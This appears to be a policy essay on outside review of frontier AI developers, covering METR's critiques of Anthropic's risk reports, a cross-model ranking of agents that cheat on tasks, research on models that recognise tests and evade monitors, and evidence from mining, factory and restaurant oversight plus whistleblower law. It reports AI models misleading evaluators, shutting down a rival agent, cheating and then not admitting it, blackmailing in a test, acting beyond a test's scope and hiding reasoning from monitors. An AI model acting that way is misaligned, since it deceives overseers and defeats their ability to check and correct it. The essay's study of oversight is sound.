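Anthropic publishes long reports that argue for a conclusion about the risk of catastrophe, since no one can calculate an impact ratio for it. METR reviews parts of these reports. In its 186-page report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In controlled tests, its Claude Mythos 5 model had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent.

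In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says that its models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little damage, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. It adds that its safeguards would probably limit the harm in many of the remaining cases. An error in one of these claims would not matter much if the others were sound.

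METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

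METR and Anthropic therefore gave the same rating for different reasons. METR's reason is much less reassuring, because a lack of capability lasts only until someone trains a more capable model, while good safeguards might still work on the next one. Anthropic has already moved on to Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR's review does not cover.

METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. This is good evidence for giving reviewers confidential access.

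Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on the internal report, so they could spot a weak argument but not an error in the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR says it made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews, but these are not a response to its criticism, since Anthropic had announced the embedded programme five days before the review came out.

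METR had much more material for its review of another part of the same report, on the danger that AI will speed up research faster than people can manage the consequences, because Anthropic shared extensive internal data as well as the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold already. METR published this opinion about 16 weeks after July 15, the date to which its assessment of the models applies, and that delay made it less useful as an early warning.

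The accompanying study of Anthropic's research found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR estimates that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. Chan and Huamani report METR's doubts about this figure in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The speed-up may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it was.

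Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis and announce new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It is unclear how many of those measures Anthropic would have taken without the review.

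### What the reviews changed

METR's work at Anthropic has most visibly affected the company's written reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without redactions, and Anthropic revised its risk report during the review. In early 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match the later one.

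METR was more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Here too, METR wrote a second review to account for planned changes, and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

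Better reports are useful because officials and other researchers rely on them, but a company can improve its argument without making its model any safer. METR's reviews of the August report also came out months after the date they assessed, when Anthropic was already using the models. That was too late to influence that release, though the reviews could still influence the next one.

Preparing for METR led Anthropic to search more thoroughly for incidents. After it found the hacking case that its first search had missed, the company expanded the search to roughly 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these, which Claude then examined more closely. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but it depends on how well one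 of Anthropic's own models can recognise misconduct by others.

METR also reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents in July, and OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Outside testing can itself cause problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with some safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published a report on the incident in August and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.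 In October, AISI and Anthropic each published a further investigation. Reviewers that run dangerous tests evidently need some of the same controls as developers, and the same duty to report accidents.

### Gray Swan's public ranking

METR's reviews each cover one company in detail and are hard to compare. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) instead runs the same tests on models from different developers. One measure is how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

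| Model | Developer | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A rate as low as 0.8 percent requires more than a hundred runs, and with that many runs, chance could not explain a gap of 62 percentage points. A business choosing an agent to work unsupervised would have good reason to ask more questions about the two models at the bottom.

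The table is less useful for ranking companies, since Google's two models are 55 points apart. It is also consistent with the idea that cheating depends on how a developer trains a model. AISI reached a similar view after it tested five leading models in 475 runs each and found that all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The more capable models in that study were not more likely to cheat. If the cause is mostly training, developers can address it.

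Small differences in a ranking deserve less attention. A model that cheats in 5 percent of all runs still has a 36 percent chance of a perfect record in a 20-run test (0.95 to the 20th power). More runs reduce this problem, but they do not make the scenarios representative. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) reports that another 2026 study of AI misconduct used 20 runs per model and scenarios chosen to expose failures, and that its researchers warned that the results could not support a general safety ranking.

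Detection is also imperfect. NIST, the US government's standards institute, said its counts of cheating show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. A model that hides its cheating well could get a better score than one that cheats clumsily. The percentage of runs with cheating also does not measure severity, because looking up an answer and attacking someone else's computer would each count as one run.

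A public ranking gives developers a reason to improve, as the face-analysis audit did, but they may improve only on the test. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of one fictional scenario. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that several later models never did so in the original test. Exame reports that the company also cautioned that the models might have had information about the test, and that good results there did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) describes the company's warning that results can change with the order of the answers or a switch from multiple-choice to open questions. Anthropic has an interest in how people read such scores, but its warning applies equally to the tests on which it does well.

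Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have had a measurable effect. It also measures misbehaviour on tasks, which is only indirectly related to catastrophic risk. Cheating would matter most if developers relied on AI agents to do safety research, where a false success could be hard to spot.

### When a model recognises a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving in much the same way when nobody is testing it. That was a safe assumption for face-analysis software, which could not detect that a photograph came from Buolamwini and Gebru. A frontier model may detect signs of a test, such as a company in its instructions that seems fictional or a task that looks like an exam, and then behave better than it otherwise would. Its test results may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

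AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). In its August report, Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. Sabotage in a test shows that a model can and sometimes will sabotage its work, while good behaviour may mean either that the model is trustworthy or that it recognised the test.

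One way around this is to watch what models do in real work, usually with a second AI system that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind that announcement, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

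Part of the trouble is that models can now do more without writing down their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring worthwhile.

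Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's study of cheating, models both admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had written almost nothing about the step where they cheated. Others had considered whether an action would be cheating and then done it anyway.

Access to a developer's records is more valuable to outside reviewers than another set of test questions. Records of ordinary work show what a model did when there were fewer signs of a test, and training records may show when an unwanted behavior began.

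## Do disclosure and inspection reduce harm in other industries?

Nobody has run a controlled study of whether disclosure or inspection makes AI developers safer. Economists have run several on mines, factories and restaurants, comparing businesses affected by a new rule with similar ones that were not. These studies measure everyday harms such as injuries and pollution, so they are more relevant to societal risk than to catastrophic risk.

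### Publishing safety records

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Companies that own US mines and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission must now list their serious safety citations in those reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must announce it within four business days. The government had already been publishing this information online since 2000, on a website that ranked 54,506th in the country for traffic.

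The rule therefore tested whether it matters who sees information that is already public. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines covered by the rule with 23,533 others, using records from 2002 to 2013. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 percent at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13 percent. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which cost their employers about 0.9 percent of revenue.

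The fall in citations would be weak evidence by itself, because an inspector who knows that investors will see a serious citation might write a milder one instead. But Christensen and colleagues found no increase in the milder citations, which companies do not have to disclose, and fewer miners were getting hurt.

Investors seem to be part of the explanation. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 percent when companies announced an imminent danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investing. Senior managers also had to sign off on reports that now included the company's safety record, so it was harder for them to claim they didn't know about it.

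Public companies can leave out a cybersecurity incident they consider immaterial, but the mining rule requires mine owners to report every serious citation. A similar rule for AI incidents would leave companies less room to decide that an event was too minor to mention.

Publicity about one company can also change how other companies behave. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending local newspapers and trade magazines a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but it was far more likely to appear in the news, so Johnson could compare what inspectors later found at the neighbours of each.

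When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a press release about safety violations at one workplace, it led to 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Violations fell by less at workplaces up to 50 kilometres away, and fewer workers were injured or killed, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

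Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. An earlier draft (Johnson 2017) gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the number depends heavily on the method of calculation. By either estimate, a press release would be an efficient use of resources for an agency that, with its state counterparts, inspects less than one percent of workplaces a year.

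The press releases led employers to improve only in areas where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The most likely reason is that workers needed some bargaining power to use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions.

This spillover differs from what happened after the face-analysis audit, when Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still had high error rates. Employers who read about a neighbour's penalty knew that the same agency could inspect them next, whereas Amazon and Kairos faced no such inspections.

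Since 1999, Massachusetts has required local drinking water suppliers to send customers a yearly report, under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Public Notification Requirements*. Johnson lists a 2008 study by Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead among those that found improvements after this kind of disclosure. Households can rarely switch suppliers, so any pressure probably comes from complaints and local politics rather than lost customers.

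### The restaurant grades that seemed to prevent illness

For years, the best-known evidence for disclosure came from Los Angeles County, which introduced restaurant hygiene grades for display in January 1998. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after that. *Full Disclosure*, the book behind the "action cycle", treated the Los Angeles grades as a model for other disclosure policies.

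The finding did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The longer record showed that a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California had peaked around 1994. Illness in Los Angeles was already falling when grading began, while Northern California, which made up much of the comparison group, had never had the outbreak.

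Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading, and found the same apparent effect. The benefit disappeared when they instead compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and corrected a restrictive assumption in the statistical model.

Jin and Leslie accepted that results with the correction were more trustworthy, but suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene throughout the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that admissions had been falling since 1994. The outbreak appears to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch, which later pasteurised its eggs. This explains the decline much more simply than the idea that restaurant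 grades in Los Angeles County prevented illness in San Diego.

Letter grades may still work elsewhere. Food Safety Magazine reports that salmonella infections in New York City fell by 5.3 percent a year after the city introduced them in 2010, with no similar trend in the rest of the state. But this again compares one city with the rest of its state, and that kind of comparison gave a wrong result in Los Angeles.

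Nobody has overturned Jin and Leslie's other findings, that inspection scores rose and that customers paid attention to the grades. So restaurants' scores improved, but there is no good evidence that fewer people fell ill. Some of the improvement may have come from changes in inspectors' scoring rather than in the kitchens. Christensen and colleagues note that inspectors became more likely to award a score just above the cutoff for a better grade once they knew customers would see the grades.

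AI developers' scores on a transparency index or a ranking of model behaviour could rise in the same way. Developers might also make their results look better by choosing easier cases. Ho and colleagues cite a study which concluded that report cards for heart surgery did more harm than good, because hospitals changed which patients they treated.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experiment on auditing took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit since 1996. An auditor visited each factory three times a year to measure pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, then sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

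Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency got more work. The rules were otherwise strict on paper: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

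For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent teams to measure the same pollutants again and check how accurate the auditors' reports were. Auditors working under the old system had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. The independent teams found that 59 percent were over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of readings.

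The researchers and the regulator then tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They applied it to about half of the plants, chosen at random, through 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old rules.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it had agreed | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
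| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Another team repeated a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings matched the other team's |

The parts of the reform support each other. Random assignment stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but an auditor whose fee does not cover the laboratory work will still be tempted to invent numbers. A higher fee solves that problem, but an auditor could take a bribe on top of the fee unless there is a chance that someone will repeat the measurements.

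False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at plants under the reformed system, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not just from hiring better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mainly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

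The reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It also used those penalties, cutting off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. Honest reports would have given factories little reason to clean up if the regulator had never acted on them.

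The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. There is some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, since the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped just as the bonus began.

### Are more inspections better?

Government inspections can reduce harm. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state picked at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales.

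Gujarat's regulator had much less success when it just inspected more. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for a group of plants by adding random visits. The trial covered 960 plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the paper. The plants that got extra visits were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but they improved their compliance only slightly.

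The researchers suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it visits half of them less than once a year and may visit the ones it expects to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator still had poor information about which plants were dirty, so better monitoring would have helped it choose.

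There are few enough frontier developers for an inspector to visit them all, but it is hard to know where to look inside each company. An assessor who may examine only one training run, as METR will at OpenAI, is unlikely to discover a more serious problem elsewhere in the company. Random checks would make it harder for a company to hide things, but an inspector also needs incident records and tips from staff to know which team to ask about.

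### Does AI meet the conditions for success?

The successful cases had some combination of a simple measure of harm, people who could act on it, inspectors whom the inspected company did not pay, and repeat checks. This list comes from a handful of studies, none of which tested each condition separately, but it is still useful for judging AI proposals.

AI meets the first condition for some societal risks. Researchers can count how often face-analysis software misclassifies darker-skinned women, much as a laboratory can measure particles in smoke. But a measure is not enough on its own. New York City's hiring law has one, yet employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Catastrophic risk has no agreed measure. Developers can report test scores and incidents, but no one knows what chance of disaster a given score corresponds to.

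Plants could game even Gujarat's simple measure. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly on the day and switch them off afterwards. This is one reason the repeat checks were unannounced. A frontier model that behaves differently when it detects a test creates a similar problem, even without its developer's involvement. Sampling records of the model's ordinary work is the closest equivalent to an unannounced visit.

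The European Commission has much stronger powers to act on the results than any American state, so who could act depends on where a developer operates. Investors punished mine owners for dangerous conditions, perhaps because an unsafe mine faces fines and closure. It is less obvious that they would punish an AI company for a near disaster, especially if the same model was making money.

METR comes closest to meeting the condition on payment, since it takes no fees from the companies it studies. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas the Gujarat reform assigned auditors at random as well as paying them from a central fund. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will be closer to Gujarat's old system, because developers will both choose and pay their auditors.

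A state could copy the reform by charging developers, putting the money into a fund and assigning auditors itself. New York and Illinois already plan to make large developers share the cost of their oversight systems. Finding enough auditors would be harder. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study. But only a few organisations have the skills to examine a frontier developer, and some already work with several. A randomly assigned auditor might have just spent months inside a competitor.

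Familiarity can weaken an inspection even if no money changes hands. *Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections* (2020) examined 336,208 inspections in Los Angeles for the effect of repeated contact between inspectors and restaurateurs on grades. Reviewers who work from an AI developer's offices for months will learn more than a visitor could, but they will also get to know the people they may have to criticise. Rotating some of the team would reduce this risk, but some of their knowledge would be lost.

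Repeat checks are the easiest condition for the AI industry to meet, but hardly anyone is trying to meet it. OpenAI gave its four assessors different tasks, so none of them will routinely test another's conclusions. A second group could examine a random fifth of the records the first group read to see whether it finds the same problems. The developer would have to give more outsiders access to confidential material. But reviewers have a good reason to be careful if they know someone may repeat their work, and readers could see from any disagreement how much a conclusion depends on judgement.

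### Rare disasters and near misses

A sceptic could accept all of these studies and still doubt that they apply to catastrophic risk. Economists could detect a 13 percent change because they had data on thousands of injuries at thousands of mines. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never, which would leave too few cases to measure an effect in the same way.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and a new inspection law cuts it to 0.5 percent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be about 90 percent without the law and 95 percent with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the law had worked, even though it had halved the annual risk.

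Even harms much less serious than catastrophes can be too rare to show whether a policy works. Ho and colleagues wanted to use hospital admissions for foodborne illness to judge a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, but the numbers varied so much that it would have been difficult to detect even a 20 percent improvement.

The rate of common accidents is also an unreliable guide to the risk of rare ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters. The drop in slips and falls was weak evidence about whether a tank would overflow and catch fire. Similarly, a model that gives fewer rude or biased answers is not necessarily less able to help with a biological weapon.

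Aviation and nuclear power study near misses, events that could have led to a disaster but did not. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but it had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

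The US set up a national reporting system for near misses soon afterwards. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, does not run the system. It generally waives penalties for unintentional rule-breaking if the pilot reports it promptly, though not for crimes or accidents.

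AI developers have had similar opportunities to learn from each other. If somebody had noticed Gemini's break-ins in May and immediately told the other clients of Irregular, the startup running the test, Meta and the others could have checked their own tests months earlier.

Developers currently have a reason not to search thoroughly for losses of control. California's attorney general used OpenAI's own count of them when he sued the company. The state may well be right to sue over an attack on another company, but a rival reading about the case could conclude that it is safer not to keep such a count. A reporting system like aviation's could protect companies that promptly report an escape that harmed nobody, while leaving them liable for harm and for concealment.

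A company that reports many near misses might be careless, or it might have good monitoring and honest staff. If officials ranked developers by their number of reports, they would discourage reporting. The details of each case are more useful than the count, because other companies can learn from them what to fix.

Nuclear regulators go further and estimate how close each event came to a disaster. They started because a near miss at one plant had not prevented a similar accident at another. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. In 1979, much the same sequence led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had urged the company to warn its customers, but the warning had not reached the operators at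 Three Mile Island.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now calculates the chance that a serious event at a plant would have led to reactor core damage. An event counts as a "precursor" if that chance was at least one in a million. This lets officials measure danger without waiting for a meltdown. In a simplified example, a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in a hundred when needed, so all three would fail together one time in a million. If an inspector discovers that one of them was already broken, the chance that the other two would both have failed when needed was one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

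No controlled trial has measured how many lives near-miss reporting has saved. Flying became much safer over the same decades in which aircraft, training and air traffic control improved, so the effect of reporting is hard to separate from theirs. Airlines can still use the reports to correct a confusing chart, for example, without knowing how many crashes that will prevent.

AI developers cannot yet do the calculation used for nuclear plants. Engineers know roughly how often a valve or pump fails, but nobody has similar figures for a model's training or the system that monitors it. AI safeguards may also fail together. In the attack on Hugging Face, one barrier failed while other safeguards were switched off or not in use. A capable model acting to avoid detection might defeat several protections at once, so multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent could be a serious mistake.

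A reporting system for AI would therefore have to start with descriptions of incidents rather than probabilities of catastrophe. Each time a model left its test environment, its developer could report which safeguards had failed and how long staff took to notice. Other developers could then look for the same weakness in their own systems, even if nobody could say how close the incident had come to a catastrophe.

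## Can a company's own staff and board act as a check?

A developer's own staff are usually the first to see a near miss, as happened in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. They also know things that may never appear in a report, such as which tests the company cut short before a launch. They can act as a check only if they are willing to speak and someone with power over the company listens.

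### What keeps staff quiet

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They argued that AI companies have only weak duties to tell governments what they know and none to tell the public, so staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But under broad confidentiality agreements, critics could lose shares they had already earned, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. The letter asked companies to stop banning criticism by former staff, create an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and accept open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected. It also asked them not to punish people who go public after internal channels fail.

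OpenAI said it had cancelled its non-disparagement terms, which stop people from criticising a company, for all current and former staff in May 2024. In July, whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing or danger inside their own organisation) said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's other agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protects the right to raise issues with any government agency, according to Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

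Employees can have a financial reason to stay quiet even when no contract requires it. Anthropic's stock market listing this year made many of its employees millionaires, as CBS News notes, and bad publicity could make them poorer. Some staff also feel speaking up is pointless. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible.

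Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI staff is legal. In 2024, an OpenAI representative said the company had "squeezed" the safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model into a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners. If its critics were right, the company broke a voluntary promise to the White House but probably did not break the law.

### Whom the law protects

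California's SB 53 partly fixes this. It protects certain employees who report that a developer has broken the law's safety rules. It also protects those who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a rule. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or the company's own compliance officers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. A developer cannot use a contract to stop them. An employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees, according to CalMatters.

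Large frontier developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors get a quarterly summary (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). The summary makes it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

The main weakness is the definition of a "covered employee", which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training models, would probably not have qualified, and neither would an engineer who happened to see an agent escape while working on something else. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility and weakening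 safeguards.

"Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking. Luskin (2025), another critic of SB 53, credits it with giving staff a secure reporting channel and requiring companies to tell them their rights. But the general law is least useful when conduct is dangerous yet legal, and SB 53 protects few of the people who might report such conduct.

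Illinois requires the same kind of internal channel from January 1, 2027, and lets covered employees use the attorney general's workplace hotline. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation against people who report violations of the AI law in good faith, according to LegiScan. A broader AI act that Connecticut's governor signed on May 27, 2026 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers (Faegre Drinker, *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration*, 2026), while New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

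The EU's AI Act relies on a 2019 directive that protects whistleblowers in many industries. The directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. They can report directly to a public authority and, in some circumstances, to the press, such as when the public is in imminent danger. But the directive mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. It therefore covers more people than SB 53 does, but a narrower range of concerns.

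### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*).

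OpenAI says the three researchers violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. The company had been looking for the source of an article about a new design that makes a model's reasoning harder for people to see. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's security team asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal messages, according to a summary in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

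The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because the company holds most of the evidence. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but in November the company named METR as one of its four assessors. In an open letter, the researchers also warned that their former colleagues might now be "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. That warning is harder to check, because nobody can count the concerns staff don't raise.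 OpenAI says it does not fire people for raising concerns and that it agrees with the letter's recommendations.

Even if the researchers' account is accurate, SB 53 might not protect them. They would have to show that they were covered employees and had made a protected disclosure, and METR is neither a government authority nor a company manager. This gap matters more now that companies are inviting in outside assessors, because what the assessors find will depend partly on what staff feel safe telling them. Legislators could close the gap by adding approved assessors to the list of people staff may tell.

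### Should worried staff leave or stay?

Coxon's resignation on September 8 was much more visible than most internal warnings. He wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had worked for three years in total, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself. The post drew more than 125 million views. Within days, the leaders of rival labs agreed it was time to slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents had already made people nervous, so the resignation was probably not the only reason they agreed.

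It also gave the public an informed opinion rather than new evidence. Coxon says he is not a whistleblower because he revealed no secrets and only repeated what researchers say in private. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to win would do later (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He left Anthropic after only four months, before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial stake in making the company look good. Some critics think his exit was part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he made the decision alone and then sought advice.

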